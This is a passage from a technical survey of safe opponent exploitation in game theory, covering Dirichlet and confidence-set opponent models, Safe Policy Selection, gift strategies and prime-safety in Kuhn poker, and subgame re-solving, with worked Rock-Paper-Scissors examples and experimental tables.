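|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | Middle | 0.067 | Uniform | 0 |
| 6, 3, 3 | Paper | 0.154 | Uniform | 0 |
| 12, 6, 6 | Paper | 0.200 | Middle | 0.020 |
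| 42, 21, 21 | Paper | 0.235 | Paper | 0.117 |

The guarantees are easy to check by adding s imaginary throws to the record in the most harmful way. With s = 1 and twelve real throws, the worst addition is one more scissors, which makes the counts 6 rock, 3 paper and 4 scissors. Paper then wins an average of (6 − 4)/13 = 0.154 per round.

With s = 1, a 6–3–3 split over twelve throws is enough to make the player risk a full point per round. An opponent who chooses uniformly at random would produce such a split, with any of the three actions in the lead, about 10 per cent of the time. After four throws, the player always stops playing uniformly, because the most even split possible is 2–1–1.

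More generally, uniform play stays in the assumed class only while every action's count is at most s/3 above n/3. For s = 10, s/3 is about 3.3 throws. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, the standard deviation of each count is √(2n)/3, which reaches 3.3 after 50 throws and keeps growing, so the theorem's protection against a badly chosen prior does not extend to an unrepresentative sample.

This kind of error does little harm against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, because after many observations the observed frequencies will usually be close to the true probabilities. But an opponent who can change strategy can take a full point per round from a player who has switched to pure paper.

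The player should therefore choose s based on how many observations it expects at each information set and how much it would lose from a mistake. Johanson and Bowling tested only s = 1, in hold'em, and the success of that value there does not show that it suits a game with one frequently repeated decision.

### Confidence sets

Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, base the assumed class on sampling error. Suppose the opponent has k actions and the player has observed N independent choices from a fixed strategy, with frequencies σ̂₂. The class contains every strategy σ₂ that satisfies

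$$\sum_b\hat\sigma_2(b)\ln\frac{\hat\sigma_2(b)}{\sigma_2(b)}\;\le\;\frac{(k-1)\ln(N+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the candidate strategy from the observed frequencies. The true strategy belongs to the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The player then chooses the strategy with the best worst case over the class. This is a convex optimisation problem, so it can be solved efficiently.

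Lanzetti and colleagues' objection to this divergence does not apply here, because the observed frequencies come first in the formula. If the opponent has never played scissors, the class still includes strategies that sometimes play it. The divergence is infinite only for strategies that give zero probability to an action the player has seen, and that observation already rules them out.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting strategy δ-safe. It earns at least the maximin payoff with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the opponent's strategy is fixed. Unlike an ε-safe strategy, it has no set limit on its exploitability if the true strategy falls outside the class.

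The method is much slower to take risks than the Dirichlet rule. The next table shows how many throws each method needs in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, again assuming the observed frequencies match the model.

| Method | Throws before leaving uniform play | Throws before pure paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian best response, two imaginary throws of each action | 4 | 4 |
| Dirichlet priors, s = 1 | 4 | 12 |
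| Dirichlet priors, s = 10 | 24 | 84 |
| Confidence set, δ = 0.05 | 240 | 812 |

At about 240 throws, the confidence-set player moves to roughly the middle strategy and then gradually replaces rock with paper. Some of this caution comes from a loose bound. With these frequencies, an ordinary chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level would reject uniform play after 48 throws.

The guarantee also covers only one round at a time. A player who recalculates the set after every round has more than a δ chance of being wrong at some point in a long match. Li and Huang point to sequential confidence intervals, which control the chance of any error across all rounds.

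Wang and colleagues reduce δ in proportion to 1/(N + 1) as data accumulate. They prove that the total shortfall from a best response over T rounds then grows no faster than √(T ln T), so the average shortfall approaches zero against a fixed strategy. In tests against an opponent who played rock with probability 0.6 and paper and scissors with probability 0.2 each, the expected payoff gradually approached the best possible value of 0.4.

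Their program detects changes in an opponent's strategy by comparing each new batch of observations with the earlier ones. If the frequency of any action differs significantly, it discards the old data and returns to the maximin strategy. They tested this on an opponent who played rock 80 per cent of the time for 1,000 rounds and then scissors 80 per cent of the time for 2,000. The program recovered sooner with change detection than without it, but it checked for changes only after each batch of 256 rounds. A player who used pure paper for a whole batch after the switch would lose about 180 points.

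### A test in robot table tennis

Wang and colleagues also used the method to help a robot return serves. The robot must choose a forehand, middle or backhand position before the human serves. They estimated its chance of returning the ball from 600 recorded serves:

| Robot's position | Serve to the right | Serve to the left | Serve to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 65% | 6% | 52% |
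| Middle | 41% | 56% | 74% |
| Backhand | 4% | 39% | 12% |

The maximin strategy chooses forehand about 21 per cent of the time and middle otherwise, which guarantees a return rate of 46 per cent. Backhand is never useful, because middle is better against every serve. If the server aims left and middle equally often, forehand is the best choice only when more than about 60 per cent of serves go to the right.

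Three volunteers each served more than 100 times. The first spread the serves fairly evenly, and the program soon settled on the middle position, the best choice. The second strongly preferred the right, and the program gradually moved towards forehand. The third deliberately switched from the middle and right to the middle and left after about 85 serves. The program detected the change after 100 serves, and its average over the whole session was higher than with either fixed position or without change detection.

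The researchers scored each choice by using the robot's planning software to judge whether the robot could have returned the ball. Each calculation took less than 50 milliseconds on average, so the method can run in real time. But the test provides little evidence about the method's safety against a determined opponent, because it involved only three volunteers and none was described as trying to outguess the robot.

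### Limits on trusting a doubtful belief

A player may also receive a belief from an outside source, such as a machine-learning model, without any data for judging its accuracy. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, study how well any strategy can do in this position. They measure how far its payoff falls short of that of a best response to the opponent's true strategy. The largest shortfall is called the missed opportunity when the belief is correct, and the risk when the belief may be wrong. Risk here differs from exploitability because it includes profits that the player failed to make.

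The main example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. Suppose player 1 has a belief that the opponent always plays heads, and plays the best response to it with probability λ and uniformly at random otherwise. If the belief is correct, player 1 earns λ, which is 1 − λ less than the best possible payoff of 1. If the opponent actually always plays tails, player 1 earns −λ instead of the possible 1, so the risk is 1 + λ.

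No strategy can improve on this. If player 1 falls short of the best response by at most 1 − λ when the belief "always tails" is correct, then player 1 must earn at least λ against tails, and so must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If the opponent always plays heads instead, this strategy earns at most −λ, which is at least 1 + λ below the best response. Even a player who ignores the belief and plays uniformly has a risk of 1, because uniform play earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays the same side, while the best response earns 1.

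Li and colleagues extend the upper bounds to any game with a payoff table. Let Θ be the set of strategies the opponent might use, μ a limit on the size of player 1's expected payoffs against them, and ν the payoff that a safe strategy guarantees against Θ. Let η be the largest distance between two strategies in Θ, measured by adding up the differences in their action probabilities, so that η is at most 2. Mixing the best response and the safe strategy in the same way gives

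$$\text{missed opportunity}\le(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu),\qquad \text{risk}\le(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu)+\lambda\mu\eta.$$

A narrower set Θ reduces η, which reduces the loss from trusting a wrong belief. If Θ contains every strategy and the game is fair (its value is zero), the bounds become (1 − λ)μ and (1 + λ)μ. Li and colleagues prove that in some fair games no strategy does better.

Some fair games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, allow a better trade-off. The player can put probability 2/3 on the best response to the belief and 1/3 on the action that this response beats, which is the middle strategy when the belief favours rock. This strategy misses at most 1/3 and has a risk of 4/3, while a mixture of the best response and uniform play that misses 1/3 has a risk of 5/3. The theorem therefore describes the hardest games and does not justify using simple mixtures in every game.

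Li and colleagues also prove bounds for games that move between states, with future payoffs discounted by a factor γ each round. The strategy behind these bounds weighs the two predictions of the opponent's behaviour at each state, including their effect on future payoffs. The upper and lower bounds have a similar form, but the constants are large. With γ = 0.9 and a game value of zero, the upper bound on missed opportunity for a player who ignores the belief is 411 times the largest one-round payoff. No two strategies can differ in total discounted payoff by more than 20 times that amount, so the bound gives little information about actual losses.

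Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, ask whether repeated play can resolve the doubt. Their opponent is a no-regret learner, meaning its average payoff eventually matches or exceeds that of the best single action in hindsight. The player receives a prediction of the opponent's payoffs and aims to earn nearly the Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy and letting the opponent respond.

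Handina and colleagues prove that in some games no algorithm can both come close to the Stackelberg payoff when the prediction is accurate and have no regret when it is wrong. Some opponents can steer a cautious player away from the actions that would have shown the prediction was right. Checking the prediction can also take as many rounds as finding a good strategy without it. They offer an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. It earns at least as much as the player would in one of the outcomes that two no-regret learners might reach, though that outcome may not be good for the player. The conflict does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the Stackelberg payoff is the game value and any no-regret algorithm achieves it in the long run.

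### Models that need not converge on the truth

As it collects more data, a modelling method should at least approach the true strategy of an opponent who never changes it. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if it always does this, and shows that the sampled version of the Bayesian best response is not consistent.

The program's model of the opponent is always an average of the strategies it drew from the prior before the match, so it cannot represent a true strategy that is not such an average. Ganzfried gives an example in which the opponent plays rock 80 per cent of the time, but none of the three sampled strategies plays it more than half the time.

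The method can fail even when the right average is available. In another example, the opponent plays uniformly and the samples, as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An equal mixture of the three is exactly uniform. But the posterior measures how likely it is that one of the samples produced all the data, and over time it favours whichever sample fits best. After t typical throws, the weights are proportional to

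$$0.032^{t/3},\qquad 0.018^{t/3},\qquad 0.030^{t/3}.$$

By 200 throws, the first sample has about 99 per cent of the weight. A player who responds to it chooses scissors every time and expects to win 0.2 per round, but actually averages zero against this opponent. The player could also lose a full point per round to anyone who notices the pattern.

The problem comes from the sampling, not from Bayes' rule. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a model that simply adds each throw to the Dirichlet counts does approach the true strategy. Counting is not enough in poker because folds hide the opponent's cards.

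Ganzfried's repair searches the full set of strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability density. Let y_r be the probability that the opponent chooses all the actions in sequence r. The program maximises

$$\sum_r(\alpha_r-1)\ln y_r+\sum_t\ln\Big(\sum_{r\in O_t}q_r\,y_r\Big),$$

subject to the linear constraints that make the y_r a valid strategy. The first sum represents the prior. In the second, O_t contains every sequence consistent with what the player saw in hand t, so a folded hand contributes all the possibilities at once, and q_r adjusts for the chance of each deal. If every α_r is at least 1, the expression is concave, so a standard method that climbs step by step cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

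The estimate converges only if the player's strategies together produce observations that could distinguish any two opponent strategies, and the player uses each of those strategies in a lasting share of the hands. Playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee this, so a player might have to keep making less profitable choices to gather information.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 opponents drawn from a Dirichlet prior, with 3,000 hands against each. The sampling methods used ten strategies per match. The table gives the average expected winnings per hand, measured at the last hand for the methods that learn.

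| Method | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Sampled Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Response to a strategy drawn from the posterior | 0.547 |
| Response to the most probable sample | 0.537 |
| Most profitable equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

The new method closed most of the gap between the sampled Bayesian best response and the true best response, but that gap was only 0.019 chips. All the modelling methods won more than three times as much as the equilibrium strategy, even though Ganzfried chose which equilibrium strategy to use against each opponent knowing exactly how that opponent played.

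These were favourable conditions, since every opponent kept to one strategy drawn from the prior that the programs assumed. Every modelling method also played a full best response, with no limit on exploitability. Ganzfried notes that a player could use the same model with a restricted Nash response or an ε-safe best response instead.

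## Safe exploitation in repeated games

An ε-safe best response limits the expected loss in one round, but losses add up over a match. If ε stays at 1/3, an opponent who knows the player's strategy can win about 333 points in 1,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors. A much smaller ε prevents this, but the player then wins little from anyone. The player can instead raise ε after good results and lower it after bad ones.

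### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling call their version of this idea Safe Policy Selection (SPS). The designer first chooses a schedule f of small additions to the allowance, and the match begins with ε₁ = f(1). In each round t, the player takes three steps:

1. Choose the εₜ-safe strategy σ₁ᵗ that does best against the current opponent model.
2. Play it, observe the opponent's action bₜ and update the model.
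3. Update the allowance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+u_1(\sigma_1^t,b_t)-v_1.$$

The formula uses the expected payoff of the player's mixed strategy against bₜ, which can differ from the actual result of the round. If a player mixes uniformly in rock-paper-scissors and happens to beat rock with paper, the expected payoff is still zero, so the win adds nothing to the allowance.

Every f(t) must be positive, and the average of f over the match must approach zero. McCracken and Bowling use f(t) = β/t, where β is the difference between the game value and the lowest payoff in the game. In informal tests, schedules that fell more slowly made the player more exploitable in the short run.

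In Rock-Paper-Scissors, β is 1, so the player starts with an allowance of 1 and may use any strategy. Suppose the model stays at rock 1/2, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4, but the opponent plays rock once and then only scissors.

| Round | Allowance | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent's action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Rock | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 |
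| 3 | 1.833 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 |
| 4 | 1.083 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.333, 0.617, 0.050 | Scissors | −0.283 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333, 0.500, 0.167 | Scissors | −0.167 |

The win in the first round offsets some of the later losses. By the fifth round, the player can no longer play pure paper without exceeding the allowance. From the sixth round on, the allowance in round t is exactly 1/t if the opponent keeps playing scissors, so the player moves steadily back towards uniform play even though the model never improves.

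### The limit on total losses

The strategy in round t is εₜ-safe, so the player's expected payoff is at most εₜ below the game value. The update therefore leaves at least f(t+1) in the allowance, which is always positive. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

$$\varepsilon_{T+1}-f(T+1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_1(\sigma_1^t,b_t)-v_1\big).$$

The left side cannot be negative, so

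$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v_1-u_1(\sigma_1^t,b_t)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(t).$$

The total expected loss is at most the sum of the additions, whatever the opponent does. With f(t) = 1/t, that sum is about 7.5 points for 1,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors and 14.4 points for a million, so the average loss per round approaches zero. The bound is tight, since the player's expected loss after five rounds in the table is 2.283 points, which equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5.

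This also limits what an opponent can gain by faking a weakness. The opponent can win back the points they lost while faking it, plus at most 7.5 more over 1,000 rounds, however well they predict the player's choices. An agent using fictitious play has no such protection.

The bound applies to expected payoffs, and luck can make the actual score much worse. Even with uniform play, the standard deviation of the score over 1,000 rounds is about 26 points. McCracken and Bowling warn that the guarantee no longer holds if an action affects later rounds as well as the immediate payoff, for example by moving the game to a different state.

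### Results with 24 competition programs

McCracken and Bowling tested SPS on the 24 opponent-modelling programs from the RoShamBo competition. They added SPS to one program at a time and left its rivals unchanged. The program still recommended an action each round, but SPS chose the strategy that played this action as often as the allowance permitted. They compared each program's average score with and without SPS.

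Fifteen of the 24 programs improved significantly at the 99 per cent confidence level. Four scores fell, none of them significantly. All 24 programs finished with positive totals, including the five that had negative totals without SPS.

The researchers repeated the tests with Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that chose between the program's recommendation and a random action, favouring whichever had earned more so far. The table gives selected programs' total scores against all 24 rivals.

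| Program | Unmodified | With SPS | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| Simple Modeller | 2,786 | 2,868 | 2,529 |
| ACT-R Lag2 | 1,790 | 1,784 | 1,373 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Knucklehead | −5,810 | 154 | −550 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The improvement came from smaller losses. Without SPS, RussRocker4 lost 519 points to Iocaine Powder and 530 to Phasenbott, the two strongest programs. With SPS, it lost 14 and 6, and it still beat the weakest programs by about as much as before. Across all the matches that programs had been losing, the average result with SPS was −3.7 points. In matches they had been winning, SPS lowered their result by about 4.5 points on average.

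The two large exceptions were both against Peterbot, where ACT-R Lag2's average win fell from 397 points to 196 and Knucklehead's fell from 803 to 279. McCracken and Bowling suggest that a small change in one program's play can make the other play in a very different style. SPS guarantees a minimum payoff, but not that the player will win as much as the unmodified program would have.

Hedge has a guarantee of this second kind. In the long run, its average payoff is at least as good as the better of its two options. In these matches, however, it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs. SPS did significantly better than Hedge with 16 programs and significantly worse with one. Part of the reason is that Hedge could only mix the recommendation with random play, which gains less than an ε-safe best response at the same level of risk.

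McCracken and Bowling compare SPS to insurance. In the tournament, it made very weak programs mediocre and barely improved the best ones. The rival programs had no information about SPS and did not try to exploit it, so the tournament measures how much performance SPS gives up in ordinary play. The evidence that SPS protects against a determined attacker comes from the proof.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) also combines equilibrium play with no-regret learning, but for the harder case of bandit feedback, in which the player learns only the payoff of the action it chose. The method requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, as uniform play does in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve much on the method's regret bound.

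### Exploitation without any expected loss

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) see SPS's reliance on an infinitely long match as its main theoretical drawback. After any finite number of rounds, the player may still be a few points below the game value. A stricter standard requires the player's total expected payoff over T rounds to be at least T times the game value against every opponent. Playing an equilibrium strategy every round meets this standard, but it is less obvious that a player can meet it while exploiting an opponent.

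In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that this was impossible. They later disproved their own conjecture in work they presented at a conference in 2012 and published in full as *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Safe exploitation is possible if the opponent can make a mistake that costs them something even against an equilibrium strategy. Formally, an opponent's strategy σ₂ is a gift strategy if the player has some equilibrium strategy σ₁\* with

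$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)>v_1.$$

The gift is the difference between the two sides. A player who receives a gift is ahead of the game value in expectation, and can risk that surplus later without falling below the game value.

If a game has no gift strategies, any exploitation is unsafe. Every equilibrium strategy in such a game earns exactly the game value, whatever the opponent does, so the player has no surplus when it first uses a non-equilibrium strategy. The opponent can choose the most harmful reply in that round and play an equilibrium strategy from then on. The player then earns less than the game value in that round and never makes up the difference.

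Rock-Paper-Scissors has no gift strategies, because uniform play earns zero on average against every strategy. A safe player must therefore play uniformly in every round, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

Suppose the opponent also has a fourth action, forfeit, which always gives the player 1 point. The game value is still zero, since the opponent need never forfeit, and uniform play is still the player's only equilibrium strategy. But uniform play now earns 1 point against a forfeit. After one forfeit, the player can play pure paper for a round, because the most they can lose is the point they gained from the forfeit.

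The standard is strict because it allows no loss. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who accepts a total expected loss of 0.01 points can still exploit a fixed opponent. Suppose the player starts with an allowance of 0.01, updates it only by expected winnings and risks a quarter of it each round. If the opponent follows the usual model, rock comes up half the time and multiplies the allowance by 1.5, while paper and scissors multiply it by 0.75. One rock and one other move together multiply it by 1.125, so after about 60 rounds the allowance has typically reached 1/3. Eventually it is large enough for the player to choose paper every round and gain the full 0.25 per round on average. Against a hostile opponent, the expected loss over the whole match never exceeds 0.01.

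### Gifts in poker

Many mistakes in poker are gifts, but some costly ones are not. In Kuhn poker, the first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, which differ in a number α between 0 and 1/3. The player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α. With a queen, the player always checks, and then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. If the opponent in the second seat makes the same mistake at every opportunity, it costs them the following amount per hand:

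| Opponent's mistake | Gift in chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Folding a king to a bet | α/2 |
| Calling a bet with a jack | α/2 |
| Betting a queen after a check | (1 − 3α)/6 |
| Checking a king after a check | (1 + 3α)/18 |
| Betting every jack after a check | 0 |

An equilibrium opponent bluffs with a jack only a third of the time after a check. Always bluffing is a serious mistake, since a first player who checks every hand and calls with a queen or a king then wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is 2/9 more than the game value of −1/18. But no equilibrium strategy earns any of this gain, because when the first player calls with a queen as often as equilibrium requires, the opponent's jack loses one chip on average whether it bets or checks. If this is the opponent's only mistake, the first player never receives a gift and cannot exploit it safely.

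The other rows show that the size of a gift can depend on which equilibrium strategy the player uses. Against an opponent who bets too many queens, α = 0 earns 1/6 of a chip per hand above the game value, while α = 1/3 earns nothing extra. The equilibrium strategy that earns the most against the model is therefore a natural choice while the player builds up an allowance.

### Why the player must ignore lucky wins

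A player might be tempted to risk any points already won, on the grounds that losing them would only bring the score back to zero. This is unsafe, as two rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors show. The player mixes uniformly in the first round, so the expected payoff is zero. The player wins the round with probability 1/3, and then plays pure rock in the second round. Otherwise, the player mixes uniformly again. An opponent who knows this plays paper after losing the first round. The total expected payoff is

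$$0+\tfrac13\times(-1)+\tfrac23\times 0=-\tfrac13.$$

The first-round win was luck, and equally likely losses offset it on average. If the player risks such wins but cannot recover the losses, it ends up below the game value on average.

The player can avoid this error by counting expected winnings. Uniform play has an expected payoff of zero against any action the opponent took in the first round, so the player has nothing to risk in the second, even after a win. If the opponent were allowed to forfeit and did, the expected winnings would be 1. The player could then risk a full point, and the worst total would be 1 − 1 = 0.

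The running allowance k starts at zero and follows the SPS update without the additions:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_1(\sigma_1^t,b_t)-v_1.$$

If the player's strategy in each round has an exploitability of at most kₜ, the allowance never becomes negative. After T rounds, the allowance equals the player's total expected payoff minus T times the game value, so the player has met the standard. This holds regardless of how good the opponent model is. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) uses a similar allowance that grows when the other player cooperates.

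### Three ways to spend the allowance

Ganzfried and Sandholm propose several algorithms that keep to this limit, and Jeary and Turrini adapt three of them. The algorithms differ in when the player uses the allowance.

*Risk what you've won in expectation* lets the player risk up to kₜ immediately. In each round, the player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the model among those with an exploitability of at most kₜ.

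In *Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible*, the player uses the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against the model until the allowance covers the risk of an ordinary best response. The player then switches to the best response, but returns to the equilibrium strategy whenever a loss makes the best response too risky again.

In *best equilibrium followed by full exploitation*, the player saves the allowance for the end of the match, switching to the best response only when kₜ is at least the number of remaining rounds multiplied by the best response's exploitability. Unlike the other two versions, this one requires the player to know how long the match will last.

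The choice matters even when the model is accurate. Suppose that in the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors game with a fourth action, a forfeit gives the player only 0.25 points. After one forfeit by an opponent who otherwise follows the usual model, the player has an allowance of 0.25. Under the first algorithm, the player immediately chooses rock with probability 0.333, paper with 0.583 and scissors with 0.083. This earns 0.5 against rock, raising the allowance to 0.75, but loses 0.25 against paper or scissors. Half the time, the player has used up the whole gift after one round and must wait for another.

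Under the second algorithm, the player mixes uniformly until there have been four forfeits, then plays pure paper. This never wastes a small allowance, but the player misses the profit it could have made in the meantime. Risking the allowance immediately, as the first algorithm does, has a positive expected return when the model is right, and winnings from exploitation increase the allowance just as gifts do.

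### Measuring gifts when the opponent's cards are hidden

In poker, an observed action does not reveal what the opponent would have done with other cards. The player therefore cannot calculate the expected payoff against the opponent's full strategy, which the update requires. Jeary and Turrini describe a rule for games in which both players show their cards after every hand. The player considers all the opponent's strategies that would have produced the observed actions with the cards shown. From these, the player picks the one that does the most harm, τ₂ᵗ, and updates the allowance as if the opponent had used it:

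$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_1(\sigma_1^t,\tau_2^t)-v_1.$$

If the opponent chose a pure strategy for the hand, it is among those the player considered, so the rule never credits the player with more than the opponent actually gave up. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure ones, so the same holds on average.

The rule can greatly understate a gift. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy with α = 1/3 and bluffs with a jack, and the opponent folds a king. The player wins 1 chip instead of losing 2, a difference of 3 chips. This combination of cards and bluff occurs in only one hand out of 18. The rule uses the mistake's average cost over all deals, so it adds only 3/18, or 1/6 of a chip.

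An opponent who always folds a king to a bet loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. The player sees this mistake in only one hand in 18 and receives no credit in the others, because the rule assumes that the opponent plays perfectly with any cards that did not appear. The allowance therefore grows by an average of 1/108 of a chip per hand, one eighteenth of the opponent's actual loss.

If a fold hides the opponent's cards, a cautious player can apply the same rule to every card the opponent might have held and record the smallest gift. In this example, the folded card could have been a queen. Folding a queen doesn't lower the opponent's average payoff against this equilibrium strategy, so the player must record a gift of zero. The guarantee still holds, but the player never gets credit for the gifts the opponent makes by folding kings.

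### Results in Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested the three algorithms on two larger versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and the other with four possible bet sizes. The exploiting player always acted first. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and they repeated every match 40,000 times. The opponent model started from five imaginary hands of near-equilibrium play.

The player faced four kinds of opponent. The first chose every action at random, and the second played a near-equilibrium strategy. The third deviated from that strategy by up to 0.2 in its action probabilities. The fourth acted at random for 100 hands and then played a perfect counter-strategy for the remaining 900.

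The next table gives winnings in chips per hand in the six-card game, with a margin of error of at most 0.0006. In these tests, the player began with a near-equilibrium strategy that guaranteed −0.0611 chips per hand, and used that same strategy wherever the original algorithms call for the best equilibrium strategy against the model.

| Method | Random opponent | Opponent with small errors | Random, then counter-strategy | Near-equilibrium opponent |
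|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy throughout | 0.1407 | −0.0376 | −0.0412 | −0.0611 |
| Full exploitation at the end | 0.1717 | −0.0370 | −0.0420 | −0.0611 |
| Full exploitation when possible | 0.2017 | −0.0366 | −0.0397 | −0.0611 |
| Risk what you've won in expectation | 0.2701 | −0.0360 | −0.0352 | −0.0609 |

Using the allowance at once worked best. Against the random opponent, it won nearly twice as much as the near-equilibrium strategy. It also did best against the opponent who changed strategy, finishing about 26 chips above the guaranteed total after 1,000 hands, compared with 20 for the near-equilibrium strategy. Saving the allowance for the end was slightly worse than not exploiting this opponent at all, because by then the player was relying heavily on a model of behaviour the opponent had abandoned after 100 hands.

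The best algorithm's gain against the opponent with small errors was only 1.6 chips over 1,000 hands. Such an opponent makes few mistakes that lose chips to an equilibrium strategy, and the cautious update may have counted only part of those losses. The same algorithm did better in the game with four bet sizes, where there are more ways to make mistakes. It raised the average result from −0.0269 to −0.0097 against this kind of opponent, and from 0.2389 to 0.5826 against the random one.

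### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

The original algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy. For games such as no-limit hold'em, researchers have only approximations, computed in smaller abstract games. Jeary and Turrini put the two-player version at 10¹⁶¹ decision points. An approximate strategy σ₁⁰ is itself somewhat exploitable, so it is unsafe by the strict standard even before the player tries to exploit the opponent.

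Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of this starting strategy:

$$v_1'=\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1^0,\sigma_2)=v_1-\mathrm{ex}(\sigma_1^0).$$

A method is called prime-safe if its total expected payoff over T rounds is at least T · v₁′. Adapting the three algorithms requires replacing v₁ with v₁′ throughout and using σ₁⁰ in place of the best equilibrium strategy. The same proof then shows that the exploiting player does no worse in expectation than σ₁⁰ would against its most harmful opponent.

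The lower baseline lets the player risk more. Whenever an opponent fails to fully exploit the weaknesses in σ₁⁰, the expected payoff is above v₁′, and the algorithm counts the difference as a gift. Even a perfect equilibrium opponent can give such gifts without making a mistake.

To test this, Jeary and Turrini computed starting strategies in games with three, four or five cards and translated them to the six-card game. The table shows the results, in chips per hand, for the algorithm that uses its allowance at once.

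| Game used to compute the starting strategy | Guaranteed payoff v₁′ | Random opponent, no exploitation | Random opponent, with exploitation | Random, then counter-strategy, with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cards | −0.0611 | 0.1407 | 0.2701 | −0.0352 |
| Five cards | −0.0721 | 0.0501 | 0.3710 | −0.0347 |
| Four cards | −0.0750 | 0.0791 | 0.4004 | −0.0339 |
| Three cards | −0.0978 | 0.0356 | 0.4813 | −0.0472 |

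The least accurate starting strategy won the least from the random opponent when played without exploitation, but led to the highest winnings when exploitation was added. Its guarantee was 0.0367 chips per hand lower than the six-card strategy's, or about 37 chips over a match. It also did worst against the opponent who changed strategy.

The loss was much larger in the game with four bet sizes. A starting strategy computed for a single bet size guaranteed only −0.2972 chips per hand, compared with −0.0556 for one computed in the full game, a difference of about 242 chips over 1,000 hands. Against the opponent who changed strategy, exploitation starting from the single-bet-size strategy lost 0.1547 chips per hand, while exploitation starting from the full-game strategy won 0.0024.

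A player with an accurate equilibrium strategy who is willing to lose an extra 0.0367 chips per hand can also get a larger allowance by adding that amount to it every round. This gives the same guarantee without the weaknesses of the three-card strategy, and the player can choose the size of the risk. Jeary and Turrini did not test this alternative, so their results do not show how much of the extra profit came from the lower baseline itself. Prime-safety is more useful when the approximate strategy is the best one available.

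The player must still know v₁′, which means computing the worst case of the starting strategy in the full game. Full exploitation when possible also requires computing an ordinary best response and its exploitability in every round. Risking the allowance at once takes more computation because the player must find the best strategy among all those within the limit. Jeary and Turrini therefore suggest that full exploitation when possible may be more practical in large games, even though it wins less.

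## Exploitation in large games by search and by trained networks

The algorithms for repeated games compute a new whole-game strategy whenever the allowance or the opponent model changes. In a game as large as hold'em, this takes too long between hands. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, timed restricted Nash responses on Flop Hold'em, a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The computation did not converge in ten seconds of processor time per hand, and a longer version took about 190 seconds per hand.

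Programs for large games therefore compute a strategy in advance, called the blueprint, and improve it during play. The blueprint is usually an approximate equilibrium. When play reaches a certain point, the program re-solves, meaning it computes a new strategy for the subgame, the part of the game that can still follow. Schmid describes CFR-D, an algorithm that stores a strategy only for the early part of the game and computes the rest on demand, which saves memory but takes more time. An exploiting agent can also use re-solving to apply its latest opponent model.

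### Why re-solving can raise exploitability

A chess program can search from the current position and ignore how the game got there. In a game with hidden information, good play in a subgame depends on how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, and the opponent's earlier choices affect those probabilities. The simplest method, called unsafe re-solving, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far and solves the subgame with the resulting probabilities fixed.

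Unsafe re-solving can make a strategy exploitable in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose the opponent chooses first and hides the choice, so the subgame consists of the player's reply. If the blueprint is uniform play for both sides, unsafe re-solving treats the hidden choice as equally likely to be rock, paper or scissors. Every reply then earns zero on average, so the solver may return pure paper. A real opponent can choose scissors every time, so exploitability rises from 0 to 1.

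*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) gives a similar coin-toss example. Unsafe re-solving makes the second player always guess heads, so the first player can profit by continuing only when the coin lands tails. The paper adds that unsafe re-solving sometimes produces strategies with low exploitability but doesn't guarantee them.

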